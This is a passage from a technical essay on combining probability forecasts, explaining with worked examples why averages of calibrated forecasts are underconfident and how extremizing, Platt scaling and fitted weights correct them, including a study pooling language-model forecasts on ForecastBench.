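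Satopää, Jensen and colleagues measure the information two forecasters share by the covariance of their forecasts, which is the average product of the forecasts' departures from their means. If Forecaster 2 knows everything that Forecaster 1 knows, the covariance is Var(X₁), the measure of all of Forecaster 1's information. In the two-signal example, the covariance is zero.

### What forecasters report and what they know

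The best aggregate uses only the reported numbers, while the oracular aggregate uses all the information behind them. Because that information determines the reports, the oracular aggregate has at least as much variance as the best aggregate, and its error is no higher. The two aggregates are the same in the two-signal example.

They differ when a report mixes evidence that whoever combines the forecasts would need to see separately. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (2025) uses a version of the framework in which the outcome is a sum of independent pieces of evidence, each visible to some subset of the forecasters. Suppose there are three pieces, u, v and w, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is Y = u + v + w. Forecaster 1 sees u and w, and reports u + w because v has mean 0. Forecaster 2 sees v and w, and reports v + w. The outcome has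 variance 3 and each forecast has variance 2, so each forecaster's mean squared error is 1.

Together, the forecasters know the outcome exactly, so the oracular aggregate has an error of 0. But if both report 1, the outcome could be 1, because both are relying on w = 1, or 2, because they have separate evidence, u = 1 and v = 1. The best aggregate of the reports is the same in both cases. It is two thirds of their sum, which is 4/3 here. Its variance is 8/3 and its error is 1/3.

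In terms of the evidence, this aggregate equals ⅔u + ⅔v + (4/3)w, so it gives the shared evidence too much weight and the private evidence too little. Satopää explains that an efficient combination has to balance these two distortions. Reducing the weight on w to its correct value of 1 would also reduce the weights on u and v to one half.

The reports can be worthless even when the forecasters jointly know everything. Neyman's example is equivalent to a light with two switches, which is on when exactly one switch is up. Each switch is independently up half the time, and each of the two forecasters sees a different switch. Seeing one switch doesn't change the probability that the light is on, so both forecasters always report 0.5. The best aggregate is also 0.5, with an error of 0.25, although the forecasters could work out whether the light is on if they told each other what they saw.

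A slight change makes the same reports very informative together. Let the event have probability 0.5 + 0.01s₁ + 0.01s₂ − 0.4s₁s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are again +1 or −1. Each forecaster now reports 0.51 or 0.49, which alone is hardly better than the base rate. But each report reveals that forecaster's signal, so the two reports together determine the event's probability. It is 0.9 if the forecasters disagree, 0.12 if both report 0.51, and 0.08 if both report 0.49. The best aggregate has a variance of 0.1602, compared with 0.0001 for each forecaster. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) makes the general point that several calibrated forecasts can together contain information that none of them contains alone, so the best individual forecaster can be too weak a benchmark.

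The expected squared errors in these examples are:

| Example | Base rate or mean | Each forecaster | Best aggregate | Oracular aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two signals | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Three pieces of evidence | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Two light switches | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Switches with a slight tilt | 0.25 | 0.2499 | 0.0898 | 0.0898 |

The difference between the last two columns is the most one could gain by asking forecasters for their reasons as well as their numbers. No formula applied to the numbers alone can achieve this gain, so the best aggregate is the fairer standard for judging an aggregator.

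### The best aggregate varies at least as much as any forecaster

Let B = E[Y|X₁, …, Xₙ] be the best aggregate of calibrated forecasts. It uses all the reports, including that of any single forecaster j. Averaging B over the other reports gives

E[B|Xⱼ] = E[Y|Xⱼ] = Xⱼ,

so Xⱼ is a calibrated forecast of B. Applying the variance identity once more gives

Var(B) − Var(Xⱼ) = E[(B − Xⱼ)²] ≥ 0.

The best aggregate is therefore at least as variable as every individual forecast. The variances are equal only if B always equals Xⱼ, which means the other reports add nothing to forecaster j's. Satopää and Ungar prove the inequality using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality instead, and call the property variance expansion.

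If the forecasters are calibrated, an aggregate with a lower variance than one of their forecasts cannot be the best aggregate. In the two-signal example, this rules out the simple average, whose variance of 0.02 is half that of either forecast.

The test does depend on the forecasters' calibration. The coin-tossing forecaster has a variance of 0.25, but the best aggregate should ignore them.

An aggregate can also pass the test without being the best. Satopää proves that an aggregate of calibrated forecasts is efficient, meaning that it loses none of the reported information, exactly when it is calibrated and at least as variable as the best aggregate of every subgroup of forecasters. Sufficiency follows from the same triangle, because a calibrated aggregate X is a function of the reports, so its average squared distance from the best aggregate B is Var(B) − Var(X), and X equals B if the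 variances are equal. The subgroups include the whole group, so applying the full condition requires the variance of B, which is usually unknown. In practice, the theorem is therefore more useful for showing that an aggregator is inefficient than that it is efficient.

Satopää and Ungar's simulations show how much the best aggregate's variance depends on the overlap in the forecasters' information. Both simulations had five calibrated forecasters, whose forecasts had variances from 0.12 to 0.20, and an outcome with variance 1. When the forecasters' information did not overlap, the best aggregate was the sum of the five forecasts and had variance 0.80. In the other simulation, all the forecasters knew what the first one knew, and each of the other four also had a little information of their own. The best aggregate then had variance 0.32. It was the sum of the other four forecasts minus three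 times the first, which counts the common information only once.

These aggregates should have errors of 0.20 and 0.68 by the identity. Satopää and Ungar measured 0.197 and 0.684 on 10,000 fresh draws. The best individual forecaster should have an error of 0.80 in both cases, and they measured 0.802 and 0.814.

### Ranking forecasts that are not calibrated

Without calibration, more variance can mean more error. The overreacting forecaster in the rainy town says 0.9 or 0.1. These forecasts have a variance of 0.12, four times that of a forecaster who reads the same barometer correctly. The identity would give an error of 0.21 − 0.12 = 0.09, but the actual error is 0.21, which is worse than the other forecaster's 0.18.

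For any forecast, calibrated or not, multiplying out the square gives

E[(Y − X)²] = Var(Y) + Var(X) − 2Cov(X, Y) + (E[X] − E[Y])².

Without calibration, a higher variance of the aggregate X increases the mean squared error unless the covariance with the outcome rises enough to compensate. Under calibration, the covariance always rises enough because it equals Var(X), and the squared difference between the means of the aggregate and the outcome is zero. Pohle's informed and sign-reversed forecasts both have a variance of 1, but their covariances with the outcome are 1 and −1, so their errors are 1 and 5.

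Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, break down squared error in a similar way for weather models. They work with a skill score, the fraction by which a forecast reduces the error of a simple reference forecast. If the reference is the average outcome, the skill is

r² − (r − s_X/s_Y)² − (E[X] − E[Y])²/Var(Y),

where r is the correlation between forecast and outcome, and s_X and s_Y are their standard deviations. The two subtracted terms penalize forecasts that spread out by the wrong amount and forecasts that are too high or too low overall. For a calibrated forecast both are zero, so the skill is simply r², which then equals Var(X)/Var(Y). In the two-signal example this is 16% for each forecaster and 32% for the best aggregate.

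Real forecasts are at best roughly calibrated, and even small departures from calibration may change the ranking by variance. Satopää and Ungar predicted the strength of 1,030 samples of concrete from their age and seven ingredients. Model 1 used four of these eight predictors, Model 2 used the other four, Model 3 used two from each set, and a fourth model used all eight. They also combined the forecasts of Models 1 and 2, with weights and a scale fitted to earlier outcomes. The variance of the outcome was 278.8.

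| Forecast | Variance | Var(Y) − Var(X) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 3 | 73.3 | 205.5 | 197.0 |
| Model 1 | 82.8 | 196.0 | 187.8 |
| Model 2 | 92.5 | 186.3 | 185.7 |
| Model with all eight predictors | 157.9 | 120.9 | 110.9 |
| Combination of Models 1 and 2 | 161.9 | 116.9 | 133.2 |

Variance ranks the four models correctly, but it puts the combination first even though the combination is well behind the model with all eight predictors. If neither forecast is too high or too low on average, the general formula implies that the combination's forecasts spread out about 5% too widely and the full model's about 3% too narrowly. Correcting both would give the right order, with variances of about 146 for the combination and 168 for the full model. Variance is therefore a risky way to choose between two aggregates unless their variances differ by much more than their likely calibration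 errors could explain.

### When an uncalibrated forecast satisfies the identity

If an aggregate's error equals Var(Y) − Var(X), it is tempting to conclude that the aggregate is calibrated. But suppose a forecaster says 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 equally often, and the event happens as follows:

| Forecast | Frequency of the event | Average of Y − X |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% | +0.05 |
| 0.4 | 25% | −0.15 |
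| 0.6 | 75% | +0.15 |
| 0.8 | 75% | −0.05 |

The forecasts have a variance of 0.05 and the outcome has a variance of 0.25. The error is 0.20, the difference between the two variances, so the identity holds. But none of the four forecasts matches the outcome frequency for that forecast, and the calibration error is (0.05² + 0.15² + 0.15² + 0.05²)/4 = 0.0125.

The identity holds here because two discrepancies cancel. The information content is 0.0625, which exceeds the variance of the forecasts by 0.0125, and the calibration error is also 0.0125. Replacing the forecasts with 0.25 and 0.75 would reduce the mean squared error to 0.1875. The identity is therefore necessary for calibration but not sufficient.

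A common test of forecasts in economics has the same problem. Mincer and Zarnowitz proposed in 1969 to regress the outcomes on the forecasts and check whether the intercept is zero and the slope is one. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) describes this as essentially a linear reliability diagram. A reliability diagram plots average outcomes against stated forecasts. The forecaster above passes the test because the best straight line through the four points is the diagonal, although none of the points lies on it. A miscalibrated forecaster who used only two different forecasts could not pass, since the fitted line would go through both points exactly.

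The identity alone is an even weaker check than the regression, because an overall bias can also cancel out. In the two-signal example, suppose Forecaster 1 says about 0.74 instead of 0.7 and 0.54 instead of 0.3. These forecasts are too high on average and too close together. Their variance is 0.01 and their error is 0.24, so they satisfy the identity but would fail the regression test.

If two aggregates both satisfy the identity, the one with the higher variance has the lower error, whether or not either is calibrated. Cases where an uncalibrated aggregate satisfies the identity by accident therefore don't affect the ranking, but they matter to someone who wants to take the stated numbers at face value or to know whether recalibration would help.

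For a forecast with the right overall average, the variance identity requires only that the error Y − X be at right angles to the forecast's departure from the base rate, meaning that their product averages zero. Calibration requires the error to be at right angles to every function of the forecast. One such function is +1 when the forecast is 0.6, −1 when it is 0.4, and 0 otherwise. Its product with the error averages (0.15 + 0.15)/4 = 0.075, so the forecast is miscalibrated even though it satisfies the variance identity.

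## Why an uncalibrated average can beat calibrated forecasters

In the two-signal example, the simple average of the two forecasts is uncalibrated, but its expected squared error is 0.19, lower than the 0.21 of each calibrated forecaster. The average has a variance of 0.02, and a calibrated aggregate with that variance would have a higher expected squared error of 0.25 − 0.02 = 0.23.

| Forecasts | Share of cases | Average | Frequency of the event |
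|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.7 | 25% | 0.7 | 90% |
| One 0.7, one 0.3 | 50% | 0.5 | 50% |
| Both 0.3 | 25% | 0.3 | 10% |

When the forecasters agree, which is half the time, the average is 0.2 too close to the base rate, so its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. Recalibrating the average gives 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the same values as the best aggregate. The average therefore has an information content of 0.08 and a mean squared error of 0.25 − 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.19. Forecaster 1 has no calibration error, but an information content of only 0.04.

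When Forecaster 1 says 0.7, the event happens 90% of the time if Forecaster 2 also says 0.7, and 50% of the time if Forecaster 2 says 0.3. Forecaster 1 is therefore 0.2 too low in the first case and 0.2 too high in the second. These errors cancel in the long run, so Forecaster 1 is calibrated. The average of the two forecasts is also 0.2 too low in the first case, but in the second it is 0.5, which is correct. Its errors no longer cancel, so it is uncalibrated, but it has fewer of them.

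### An average of differing calibrated forecasts is never calibrated

Any weighted average X = w₁X₁ + … + wₙXₙ, with nonnegative weights that are fixed in advance and sum to one, is also uncalibrated if the individual forecasts are calibrated and at least two with positive weight sometimes differ. It is underconfident, meaning that it varies less than its recalibrated version.

Statisticians reached this result in stages. Clive Granger showed in 1989 that an equally weighted average wastes information when half of what each forecaster knows is shared and half is private. Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera studied the case of two forecasters predicting an event in 1995, and Ranjan and Gneiting covered larger groups in *Combining probability forecasts* (2010). *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) credits Stephen Hora with a similar theorem from 2004 for pairs of density forecasts, which give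 a full probability distribution for a quantity. Satopää and Ungar then proved the result for single-number forecasts of any outcome.

Their proof computes the average's error. Because the weights sum to one, Y − X is the weighted average of the individual gaps Y − Xᵢ. Squaring it gives one product for every pair of forecasters, including each forecaster paired with themselves:

E[(Y − X)²] = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼE[(Y − Xᵢ)(Y − Xⱼ)].

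Calibration implies that E[YXᵢ] = E[Xᵢ²], so each expectation on the right equals

E[Y²] − E[Xᵢ²] − E[Xⱼ²] + E[XᵢXⱼ] = E[Y²] − E[XᵢXⱼ] − E[(Xᵢ − Xⱼ)²].

The weighted sum of the E[XᵢXⱼ] terms is E[X²]. Since X and Y have the same mean, subtracting its square from E[Y²] and E[X²] turns them into variances:

E[(Y − X)²] = Var(Y) − Var(X) − Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼE[(Xᵢ − Xⱼ)²].

In the two-signal example, the forecasts differ by 0.4 half the time, so their average squared difference is 0.08. The pair appears twice in the double sum, each time with weight ¼, which makes the last term 0.04. The error is 0.25 − 0.02 − 0.04 = 0.19, as before.

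A calibrated forecast X of an outcome Y must have a mean squared error of exactly Var(Y) − Var(X). The double sum is positive whenever two forecasts with positive weight sometimes differ, so the average has a lower error than a calibrated forecast with the same variance would have, and therefore cannot be calibrated.

Each calibrated forecast is the best forecast from some body of information. An average of calibrated forecasts that differ is uncalibrated, so it is not the best forecast from any body of information, because the best forecast is always calibrated.

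A weighted sum of forecasts can be calibrated if its weights don't sum to one or if some are negative. For example, if forecasters have independent information about a quantity with mean zero, the sum of their forecasts can be calibrated, but its weights sum to more than one. In Satopää and Ungar's simulation with heavy overlap, the best aggregate was the sum of four forecasts minus three times the fifth. Those weights sum to one, but one is negative. The positive and negative terms of the double sum then cancel, and the aggregate is calibrated.

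The underconfidence follows from comparing this error with the three-part split. Both expressions describe the same error, so

Var(M) = Var(X) + Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼE[(Xᵢ − Xⱼ)²] + calibration error,

where M is the recalibrated average. In the example, this is 0.08 = 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.02. Satopää and Ungar also compare the average with the best aggregate, because someone who always states the base rate would not count as underconfident relative to their own recalibrated version. The average is underconfident by this standard too. Its variance is below that of the most variable forecast it combines, and the best aggregate's variance is at least that high.

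Underconfidence in this sense describes the forecasts as a whole, and individual forecasts can err in other ways. In the example of the switches with a slight tilt, the event happens only 12% of the time when both forecasters say 0.51. Their average is then also 0.51, which is above the base rate when it should be below it.

### The spread of the forecasts

An older identity gives another view of the same error. It appears in Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, a paper on combining neural networks, but the algebra works for any forecasts. Write each individual gap as Y − Xᵢ = (Y − X) + (X − Xᵢ), square it, and take the weighted average over forecasters. The cross term vanishes because the gaps X − Xᵢ average to zero, which leaves

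(Y − X)² = Σᵢ wᵢ(Y − Xᵢ)² − Σᵢ wᵢ(Xᵢ − X)².

The squared error of the average forecast equals the mean squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. This holds on every question, whether or not anyone is calibrated. Suppose three forecasters say 0.6, 0.7 and 0.95, and the event happens. Their squared errors average 0.084, the variance of their forecasts is 0.022, and the average forecast of 0.75 has a squared error of 0.0625.

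The average forecast can therefore never have a higher mean squared error than its members have on average. It gains nothing if they all give the same forecast. Krogh and Vedelsby remark that a million identical networks contain no more information than one. More disagreement among the members helps only if it does not raise their average error by a larger amount.

Measuring the spread doesn't require knowing the outcomes. Since the average's squared error cannot be negative, the mean individual squared error must be at least as large as the spread. Wide disagreement therefore guarantees that some forecasts are far off, but forecasters who agree closely may still share a mistake. Krogh and Vedelsby used disagreement to choose training examples for five neural networks. At each step, they chose from 800 random inputs the one on which the networks disagreed most. The networks learned a simple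 function better this way than from randomly chosen examples.

Let D be the expected spread. The double sum in the miscalibration theorem is exactly 2D, so for calibrated forecasters the two identities say

E[(Y − X)²] = Var(Y) − Var(X) − 2D.

The spread D is subtracted twice from the error of the average forecast X. The forecasters' variances average Var(X) + D, so their mean error is Var(Y) − Var(X) − D, and averaging the forecasts subtracts another D. In the two-signal example, D is 0.02. Each forecaster's error is 0.21 and the average forecast's error is 0.19, which is 0.04 below the 0.23 that a calibrated aggregate with the same variance would have.

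The spread also determines the average's result in the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression test. When the forecasters are calibrated, the covariance between the average and the outcome is Var(X) + D, so the slope of the regression is 1 + D/Var(X). This slope is above one whenever the forecasts differ, so with enough data the test will detect that the average is uncalibrated. In the two-signal example the slope is 2, because the average goes only half as far from the base rate as it should.

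Averaging any number of calibrated forecasters can improve on the base rate by at most twice their mean individual improvement. Each forecaster's improvement in mean squared error equals the variance of their forecasts. The average's improvement equals the mean of these variances plus D, and D cannot exceed that mean.

In one example, an outcome is the sum of 20 independent pieces, each with mean 0 and variance 0.05, and each of 20 forecasters sees and reports a different piece. Each forecaster has a mean squared error of 0.95, compared with 1 for someone who knows nothing. The sum of their forecasts equals the outcome, but their average is only a twentieth of it and has an error of 0.9025. The average ranks the cases perfectly, but anyone who uses it as the forecast without multiplying it by 20 loses almost all of that information.

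### How much more information the average needs

When an uncalibrated aggregate A scores at least as well as a calibrated rival B, the three-part split tells us how their information compares. B has no calibration error, so

Var(Y) − information content of A + calibration error of A ≤ Var(Y) − information content of B.

Cancelling Var(Y) and rearranging gives

information content of A ≥ information content of B + calibration error of A.

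To match or beat a calibrated forecaster on mean squared error, an uncalibrated aggregator must have higher information content by at least its own calibration error. In the two-signal example, the average's information content is 0.04 higher than each forecaster's and its calibration error is 0.02, so its mean squared error is 0.02 lower.

More information alone does not ensure a lower error. In the earlier example where the event has probability 0.5 + 0.3s₁ + 0.1s₂ and each forecaster sees one signal, the simple average takes four different values, one for each combination of signals, so it contains everything the two forecasters know:

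| Forecast | Information content | Calibration error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Forecaster 2 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Simple average | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.175 |

The average contains more information than Forecaster 1's forecast, but its mean squared error is higher because its calibration error is larger than its 0.01 advantage in information. Ignoring Forecaster 2 would therefore be better than giving both forecasts equal weight.

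For two calibrated forecasters, the spread identity gives the exact condition. The simple average beats the better-informed Forecaster 1 when

Var(X₁) < 3Var(X₂) − 2Cov(X₁, X₂).

If the forecasts are uncorrelated, the average beats Forecaster 1 as long as Forecaster 1's variance is less than three times Forecaster 2's. In the last example it is nine times as large, so the average does worse. Shared information makes it harder for the average to beat Forecaster 1. If Forecaster 1 knows everything that Forecaster 2 knows, the covariance equals Var(X₂) and the condition becomes Var(X₁) < Var(X₂), which is impossible.

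### Shared and private information

Satopää argues that it is not quite right to blame the failings of averages, as is common, on counting shared information too many times. In the earlier example with three pieces of evidence, Forecaster 1 reports u + w and Forecaster 2 reports v + w. Their average, ½u + ½v + w, gives the shared evidence w the correct weight but halves the private evidence u and v. The average's error is 0.5, compared with 1 for each forecaster and 0.33 for the best aggregate, which gives w too much weight.

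An equally weighted average weights each piece of evidence by the share of forecasters who know it. Only evidence that everyone knows gets full weight, and Satopää points out that there is probably less of it as a group grows.

Averages should then do well when people all have the same information. Satopää's examples include the 787 visitors to a country fair in Plymouth in 1906 who guessed the weight of an ox. Their average was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. The visitors gave different guesses, whereas forecasters who made perfect use of the same information would have agreed. The average probably succeeded by cancelling individual errors, which is different from pooling what people know.

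The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, asked questions on which people were likely to have different information, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The averaged forecasts were underconfident, and moving them away from 0.5 reduced their squared error.

Satopää and Ungar measured the effect of overlap by simulating five calibrated forecasters. The "fitted average" below uses the non-negative weights, summing to one, that minimized squared error on 10,000 separate draws.

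| Overlap | Forecast | Information content | Calibration error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Best individual | 0.211 | 0.005 | 0.8024 |
| None | Simple average | 0.804 | 0.514 | 0.7185 |
| None | Median | 0.569 | 0.293 | 0.7322 |
| None | Fitted average | 0.598 | 0.291 | 0.7016 |
| High | Best individual | 0.220 | 0.006 | 0.8141 |
| High | Simple average | 0.216 | 0.014 | 0.8254 |
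| High | Median | 0.187 | 0.009 | 0.8492 |
| High | Fitted average | 0.255 | 0.017 | 0.7889 |

(The best individual's calibration error is zero in theory. The small positive figures come from estimating it on a finite sample.)

When the five forecasters' information does not overlap, the best aggregate is the sum of their forecasts, so the simple average is exactly one fifth of it. The average contains all the group's information, but its calibration error is about a hundred times the best individual's measured calibration error. It still has a lower mean squared error than the best individual, because its information content is higher by about 0.59 and its calibration error by only about 0.51.

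With high overlap, the average's theoretical information content is 0.20, the same as the best individual's. It has no lead with which to pay for its calibration error of 0.008, so its expected error is 0.808 against 0.800. The measured gap is slightly larger. (Satopää and Ungar's commentary places the best individual's win in the case without overlap, but their own figures and this calculation both place it in the case with high overlap.)

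Fitting the weights restores the average's advantage under high overlap, mostly by concentrating weight on the two best-informed forecasters. Without overlap, the fitted weight on the least-informed forecaster is zero, even though nobody else has that forecaster's information. The weights have to sum to one, so any weight on this forecaster would be taken from forecasters who know more. Krogh and Vedelsby had noted that the best weight for an ensemble member can be zero if it is too inaccurate or too correlated with the rest.

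The concrete data show the same pattern with models that are only roughly calibrated. The simple average of Models 1 and 2 has a mean squared error of 155.7, at least 30 lower than either model's. Its estimated calibration error is higher, at 31.0 compared with 9.7 and 12.0 for the two models, but its higher information content, 154 compared with 101 and 105, more than offsets this. Averaging Model 1 with Model 3, which shares two of Model 1's predictors, reduces the mean squared error only to 177.5.

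### Medians and other means

The miscalibration theorem assumes that the weights are fixed before anyone sees the forecasts. It therefore does not cover the median, which puts all its weight on whichever forecast turns out to be in the middle, or trimmed means, which drop the highest and lowest forecasts. These rules are widely used. The Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters, for instance, publishes both means and medians.

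Satopää therefore considers every mean, using a definition that goes back to Cauchy: a rule whose result always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts. Suppose one doctor looks only at a patient's MRI scan and another only at a blood test, and both put the probability that the patient is healthy at 0.9. Every mean returns 0.9. If 80% of all patients tested are healthy, and the two tests are independent given the patient's health, the probability based on both tests is about 0.95.

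This does not make every mean inefficient. In Satopää's counterexample, two forecasters predict whether a fair die will show an even number. The first learns only whether it shows a 1, and the second only whether it shows a 6.

| Die | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Best aggregate | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

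The best aggregate always lies within the range of the two forecasts, so it is a mean in Cauchy's sense. It matches whichever forecaster is certain and takes the midpoint when neither is. Each forecaster has an error of 0.20, compared with 0.18 for the simple average and 0.167 for the best aggregate.

This is possible because the aggregate may equal the lowest or highest forecast. Satopää calls a rule a strict mean if it returns the common forecast when all forecasters agree and otherwise stays strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts. No strict mean can be the best aggregate of calibrated forecasts that sometimes differ, provided each forecaster's information is finite.

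Suppose a strict mean were the best aggregate, and take the cases where it reaches its highest value, say 0.9. Each forecast is an average of the best aggregate over cases that the forecaster cannot tell apart, so no forecast can exceed 0.9. If the forecasters disagreed, a strict mean would lie below the highest forecast, and hence below 0.9. They must therefore all forecast 0.9, which is possible only if each can tell these cases from the rest. We can then set these cases aside and repeat the argument for each lower value in turn, which shows that the forecasters would always have to agree.

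The argument works only if there is a highest value to start from. Satopää constructs an exception in which two forecasters predict a proportion and can distinguish ever narrower intervals as it approaches 0 or 1. In this case there is no highest value, and the best aggregate is a strict mean. Even this mean gives two thirds of the weight to the forecast nearer an extreme, so it is more extreme than the simple average. Satopää dismisses the exception in practice because no real forecaster has infinite information.

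The theorem is weaker than the one for fixed weights. It implies that a strict mean falls short of the best aggregate, but it doesn't establish by how much, whether the mean is underconfident, or which of two means is better. In the simulations above, the simple average beats the median both with and without overlap, but the order can reverse.

Suppose an event has probability 0.5 + 0.1s₁ + 0.1s₂ + 0.1s₃, and each of three forecasters sees one signal and says 0.6 or 0.4. The median is also 0.6 or 0.4, whichever the majority says. (It always equals the lowest or highest forecast when they disagree, so it is not a strict mean here.)

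| Aggregate | Information content | Calibration error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.0300 | 0.0133 | 0.2333 |
| Median | 0.0225 | 0.0025 | 0.2300 |
| Best aggregate | 0.0300 | 0 | 0.2200 |

The median discards the size of the majority, which the average keeps. But the median stays further from the base rate, and its smaller calibration error more than makes up for the lost information. Someone who could recalibrate the result would prefer the average.

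### Averages of uncalibrated forecasters

Averaging can improve the calibration of miscalibrated forecasters, a case the theorems about calibrated forecasters don't cover. Suppose both forecasters in the two-signal example overreact, saying 0.9 instead of 0.7 and 0.1 instead of 0.3. Each now has an error of 0.25, no better than always forecasting the base rate. Their average is 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1, which is exactly the best aggregate, because the underconfidence that averaging introduces cancels their overconfidence. Its error is 0.17.

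In data on language models, calibration sometimes improves and sometimes gets worse. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) combined forecasts from 70 models on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about real events. They formed 16 groups of models that had answered at least 1,000 of the same questions. Within each group, they tested every pair that excluded the most accurate model, 1,121 pairs in total.

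They measured calibration by sorting forecasts into ten bins and averaging the absolute gap between the mean forecast and the frequency of the event in each bin. The calibration term of the Brier score squares these gaps instead, so we cannot combine their measure with the Brier score to recover the information content. The figures below count the pairs whose combined forecast did at least as well as both members of the pair.

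| Rule | Brier score | Calibration measure |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 736 (66%) | 471 (42%) |
| Fitted weights | 1,073 (96%) | 705 (63%) |

Since 736 exceeds 471 by 265, the simple average must have matched or beaten both models on the Brier score in at least 265 pairs while being less well calibrated than at least one of them. If squared gaps would give the same order, the average in each of these pairs had more information content than that better-calibrated model. The pairs are not independent evidence, though, because many models appear in several groups. Only 70 pairs had a simple average that matched or beat the Brier score of the model that Peng and colleagues had left out.

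The rule with fitted weights did much better, but it is not an average, because its weights need not sum to one. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large in one group, the weights were 0.45 and 0.23. If both models forecast 0.5, the rule returns 0.34, so it corrects the forecasts as well as combining them. In one group of finance questions, the second model in the best pair had a weight of zero to four decimal places. The pair's Brier score of 0.201, against 0.247 for the group's most accurate model, therefore came almost entirely from multiplying the other model's forecasts by 0.54.

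To check whether such corrections could explain the gains, Peng and colleagues recalibrated each weaker model separately. The best recalibrated model matched or beat the group's most accurate model in 7 of the 16 groups, while the best pair with fitted weights did so in 11. The best recalibrated model matched the best pair in only two groups. This suggests that the second model usually adds information, but the comparison favours the pairs. The largest group had 136 pairs but only 17 single models, and Peng and colleagues picked the best of each on the same questions they used to score them. They also fitted the pairs to minimize the Brier score and the recalibrated models to minimize a different score.

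## Extremizing an average, and telling information from noise

The natural way to correct an underconfident average is to move it further from the base rate, which forecasters call extremizing. In the two-signal example, doubling the average's distance from 0.5 gives the best aggregate.

Anyone extremizing an average of real forecasts has to decide how far to move it and away from what point. They also have to consider whether the forecasters disagree because they know different things or because their forecasts contain noise.

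### Stretching the average

The simplest correction is linear. Satopää and Ungar take an average X and the base rate μ, and compute

X* = μ + α(X − μ).

A factor α above 1 extremizes the average, and a factor between 0 and 1 shrinks it towards the base rate. Either way, the overall mean of the forecasts stays at μ and their variance changes by a factor of α². The expected squared error becomes

E[(Y − X*)²] = Var(Y) − 2αCov(X, Y) + α²Var(X).

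This is a parabola in α with its minimum at α = Cov(X, Y)/Var(X), the slope of the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression of outcomes on forecasts. In the two-signal example this slope is 2. Extremizing by a factor of 2 removes the calibration error of 0.02 and leaves the information content at 0.08, so the mean squared error falls from 0.19 to 0.17.

Because a parabola is symmetric, overshooting the best factor raises the mean squared error as much as undershooting it by the same amount. If the best factor is 1.2, any factor above 1.4 gives a larger error than leaving the average unchanged.

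Satopää and Ungar estimate the factor, α, from past questions by least squares. They regress the outcomes on the individual forecasts, with an intercept and with the coefficients constrained to be nonnegative. The sum of the coefficients is α, and each coefficient's share of that sum is the forecaster's weight. The intercept divided by 1 − α is the pivot, the value that the rule leaves unchanged. For 100 forecasters, this method estimates 101 numbers, while estimating how much each forecaster knows and how much each pair shares would require 5,050.

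### Which way to move a forecast of 30%

Extremizing should move a forecast away from the base rate. It is often described as moving the forecast towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, but that is right in general only when the base rate is one half. Satopää and Ungar give the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 0.3. Forecasters with no evidence about tomorrow would say 0.2, so an average of 0.3 means that the group's evidence points towards rain. The correction should therefore raise the forecast, even though 0 is the nearer extreme.

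With α = 2, the linear rule changes an average of 0.3 to 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4. With one half as the pivot, it would give 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.1. If it rains on 40% of the days when the average is 0.3, leaving the average alone adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the expected squared error on those days, while changing it to 0.1 adds 0.3² = 0.09.

### Corrections that stay between 0 and 1

The linear rule can produce probabilities below 0 or above 1. With a pivot of 0.5 and α = 2, an average of 0.8 becomes 1.1. Most corrections for probabilities therefore use a curve that stays between 0 and 1.

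One common choice works with log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which are zero at p = 0.5 and grow without limit as p approaches 1. Multiplying them by a and converting back gives

pᵃ/(pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

Machine-learning researchers call this a form of Platt scaling. Some apply it to the average probability, and others average the forecasters' log-odds and multiply the result by a. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) shows that the second method is also Platt scaling, applied to a geometric mean of the forecasts instead of the arithmetic mean.

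Ranjan and Gneiting use a different curve, the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, whose two parameters can be fitted to past outcomes. Setting both to 5 turns averages of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 into 0.901, 0.5 and 0.099, very nearly the best aggregate in the two-signal example. The log-odds formula gives 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 when a is about 2.59.

Both curves leave 0.5 unchanged in these forms, so they have the same problem as in the rain example. With a = √3, a factor that comes from a worst-case analysis, the log-odds formula turns 0.3 into 0.19, slightly below the base rate of 0.2. Multiplying the distance from the log-odds of 0.2 by √3 instead gives 0.39. The general form of Platt scaling allows this because it adds a constant to the log-odds, which moves the unchanged point away from 0.5. Unequal parameters also move this point for the beta curve.

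### Extremizing in simulations and in the concrete data

Satopää and Ungar tried the linear rule on their simulated forecasters. When the five forecasters' information did not overlap, the fitted factor was 5.01, almost exactly equal to 5, the factor that turns their average into the best aggregate. The extremized average had a mean squared error of 0.1971, compared with 0.1969 for the best aggregate and 0.7185 for the simple average.

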